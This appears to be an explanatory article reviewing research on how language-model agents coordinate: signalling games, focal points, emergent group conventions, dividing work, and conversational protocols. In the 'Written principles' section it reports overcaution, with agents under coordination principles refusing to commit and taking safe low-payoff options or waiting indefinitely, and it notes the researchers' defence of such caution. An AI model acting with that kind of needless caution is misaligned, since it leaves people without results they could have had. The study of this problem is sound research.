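Agents that chose one move at a time did well here. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in none of its 50 runs with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2%. An agent that sees both sides stuck can try something else on the next turn. GPT-5.2 still averaged −8.9, so it lost several turns.

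Programs written in advance did worse. When the two programs came from different models, 17% of runs failed. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote programs that always crossed perfectly when both came from the same run. But two of the three pairs that combined Claude programs from separate runs failed, even though the same model had written both programs from the same instructions. The average score of −68.3 fits two pairs that stayed stuck for 100 turns and one that crossed perfectly.

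The researchers did not test move-by-move agents from different developers together in the tunnel, so these agents' good results with copies of themselves may not hold with agents from other developers.

### More capable models

Greater ability did not reliably help in Cat and Dog. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall almost every time, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Letting GPT-5 mini reason longer lowered its average score from 3.2 to 0.9. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a convention that their partner did not share.

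The newer models in the study included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The table shows how often each removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol still chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another newer model, scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice.

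### Written principles

The researchers propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every developer would add to its agents' instructions. Under the hand-written version, an agent must avoid any signal whose meaning could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any assignment of roles that could be flipped. Other-play applies a similar idea during training, whereas this method only requires the agent to read the text.

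Four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) played five games of Cat and Dog in each of the 16 possible pairings. They averaged 3.3 points without help and 4.3 after seeing examples of good coordination in other games. With the principles, they scored 5 in all 80 games.

The principles may help even if only one developer adopts them. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal regardless of his instructions. If only Bob has the principles, he can decline to guess, which earns 0.5 points instead of risking −10.

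The results were less consistent across all nine tasks. The table shows how often each model failed when paired with a copy of itself, first without the principles and then with them. A failure is a score at or below a limit set for each task, such as 0 in Cat and Dog.

| Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
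| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Small card game | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Card game with two equally good conventions | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Crossing a fragile bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Picking matching cells in a grid | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Matching levers with private numbering | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

Some of the improvements are misleading. In the ten-round signalling game, agents can establish a meaning for each signal and then earn 10 points a round. Without the principles, Grok averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both took the safe 5 points in every round, for a total of 50. Only scores below 49.5 counted as failures, so the failure rate fell to zero even though Grok's score dropped by about 48% and GPT-5.2's by about 40%.

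Agents show the same caution on the bridge, which collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. One agent therefore has to cross while the other keeps stepping back. Without the principles, Grok averaged about −150, which suggests that nearly all its failures were collapses. With them, the average improved to −16, but agents waited for each other to go first, and the failure rate doubled.

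An agent that strictly followed the wording of the principles would reject "The northbound car goes first", along with most other tie-break rules, because the roles could be swapped. The principles suit games with a safe option that needs no convention. Waiting on a one-lane street is not such an option, because if both cars wait, neither gets through.

Hayler and colleagues accept that excess caution is a problem but consider it better than a catastrophic clash. They also had a program search for better wording by proposing changes and keeping those that raised scores. The resulting text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written version and tells agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations by a partner. It did better than the hand-written version for Grok 4.1 Fast, but gains for other models were modest.

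### Choosing the same thing

Language models coordinate better when they have a focal point to match. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to pick the answer that others would pick.

They measured success with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

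sum over all answers of *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

where *n* is the number of players and *m* is the number who chose a given answer. If seven of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, the index is (42 + 6) ÷ 90, or 0.53. With five possible answers, random choice would produce a match only 20% of the time.

The models often matched or beat people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones when the task was explicitly to coordinate. There the models favoured options that were central in some way, while people also used cultural cues. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer raised their scores to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it.

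The main comparison used three Llama models, two Qwen models and two GPT-oss models. Models from the same family tend to give similar answers, so seven unrelated models would probably have matched less often.

Agents may also face more than one focal point. Hayler and colleagues offered a choice between a lever worth slightly more than the others and a lever marked with a red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the arrow in all six runs. Both choices are reasonable, but two agents that choose different levers get nothing. In the card game with two equally good conventions, however, programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 because they all matched cards to actions in alphabetical order. Methods that ignore labels would have led to a safe option worth 8.

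A focal point can even settle who gets what. Aharon and colleagues used a board game in which each player assigns every disc to itself or to the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player, and it incurred few penalties. Cars on a street could also let the nearest one go first, provided one is clearly nearer.

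### Conventions that form in a group

Models can also develop a convention through repeated interaction. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. In each meeting, each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and no information that it belonged to a group.

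With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference.

In a version with two names, an agent that matched in its first meeting kept the same name 99.4% of the time, while one that failed switched 97.3% of the time. This works in a group because agents change partners. If two agents with that habit met only each other, they would usually both switch after a failure and fail again. They would match only when exactly one switched, which has a 5.3% chance each time, so matching would take about 19 attempts on average.

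The researchers also overturned established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number required depended on the model and on how strong the existing name was. Earlier theory put the threshold between 10% and 40% of a group, and experiments with people found about 25%. On a street or in a marketplace, a company with a large enough fleet might therefore impose its own convention by never adapting to anyone else's.

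Critics have argued that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such experiments in training, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a word that has worked before. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that repetition alone doesn't explain the collective preferences and tipping points. But each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments don't show how agents from rival companies would behave together.

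### Doing different things

Identical agents have a basic difficulty dividing work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that had to collect eight targets within ten steps without communicating. In one version, an agent could collect a target only if the other chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same target.

If two agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 1 − 1/*K*, or 7/8 for eight targets. They can take at most two targets per step, so eight targets require at least four steps. The chance of finishing in four is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. A better model cannot raise this limit while the agents remain indistinguishable.

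Asking each agent to predict the other raised success from 41% to 73% when the agents had to divide the targets, but lowered it from 97% to 87% when they had to choose the same one. With the coordination-friendly definition, success was 57% and 67%, respectively. Yuan and colleagues explain that this definition rules out any choice that could have been flipped, so the agents never commit.

Their own method has each agent work out whether a target needs one agent or both, plan how the whole team will divide the work, and take the part that fits its role. For example, both agents could sort the targets by name, with the leader taking the first and the follower the second. If a target needs both agents, they go to the first one together. This raised success to 99% and 100%.

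The method still needs something to tell the agents apart. With randomness switched off and identical descriptions of the agents, they divided the targets successfully in 0.7% of episodes. Labelling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Without the method, the "Leader" and "Follower" labels achieved nothing at this setting. The agents needed both a visible difference and a shared way to use it, much as two airliners need both their addresses and the rule that uses those addresses to decide which aircraft gives way.

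The success rate held up when the second agent ran a model from a different company, Google's Gemma-4-26B. This is more encouraging for mixed fleets than most of the evidence here. However, the experimenters gave both agents the same instructions and chose the leader. Two rival companies would first have to agree on the instructions and on which agent leads.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in single-move games. They told each of 13 models that its partner was the same model. A score of 0 meant doing as well as an uncoordinated equilibrium, usually a mixed one like that on the one-lane street, and 1 meant the best joint result. Several smaller models did well when both copies had to choose the same action, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones, because both copies still picked the same action.

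GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward different actions. By the argument above, indistinguishable copies could not do much better than 0, so the copies must have been distinguishable in some way. The researchers had set them up as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough, although they describe the copies as having no such index when discussing the results. Scores for the smaller models fell sharply in team games with four to six agents. The researchers did not test the two strongest models in those games because of the cost.

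### What a conversation can settle

Software agents can usually send each other messages, which should make coordination easier because one agent can tell another what a signal means. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models use this ability. Two agents each received a map of the same small maze with about half the squares hidden. They could write whatever they liked to each other, but had to agree on every move.

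Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone, even when the lone model had to combine the same two half-maps. In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 exchanged coordinates without establishing whether the row or the column came first. Agreeing on the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) did not expose the mistake, because those coordinates are the same in either order.

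The results also depended on which model spoke first. The researchers scored each attempt by the fraction of the shortest route the pair completed. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually began by defining the coordinates and the starting square, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 also considerably improved the results of two weaker models that then continued on their own.

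These are 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. Agents will still have to settle who opens the conversation, because that is also a matter of deciding who goes first.

Companies have developed protocols to standardize such exchanges. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers exchange messages and hand over tasks. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working on standards for agents. Davidson and colleagues argue that agents also need to be good at improvising, because no protocol can anticipate every situation and nobody can force every company to use the same one.

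A common message format does not by itself determine which agent goes first. Suppose two companies' coding agents both need to change the same file. With a common protocol, each can tell the other that it is about to start. If the messages cross, both agents may carry on and overwrite each other's work, or both may wait. They also need either a rule, such as giving priority to the earlier timestamp and using the lower agent number to break ties, or a program that locks the file for one of them. Either solution would take only a few lines of code, but both companies would have to adopt the same one.
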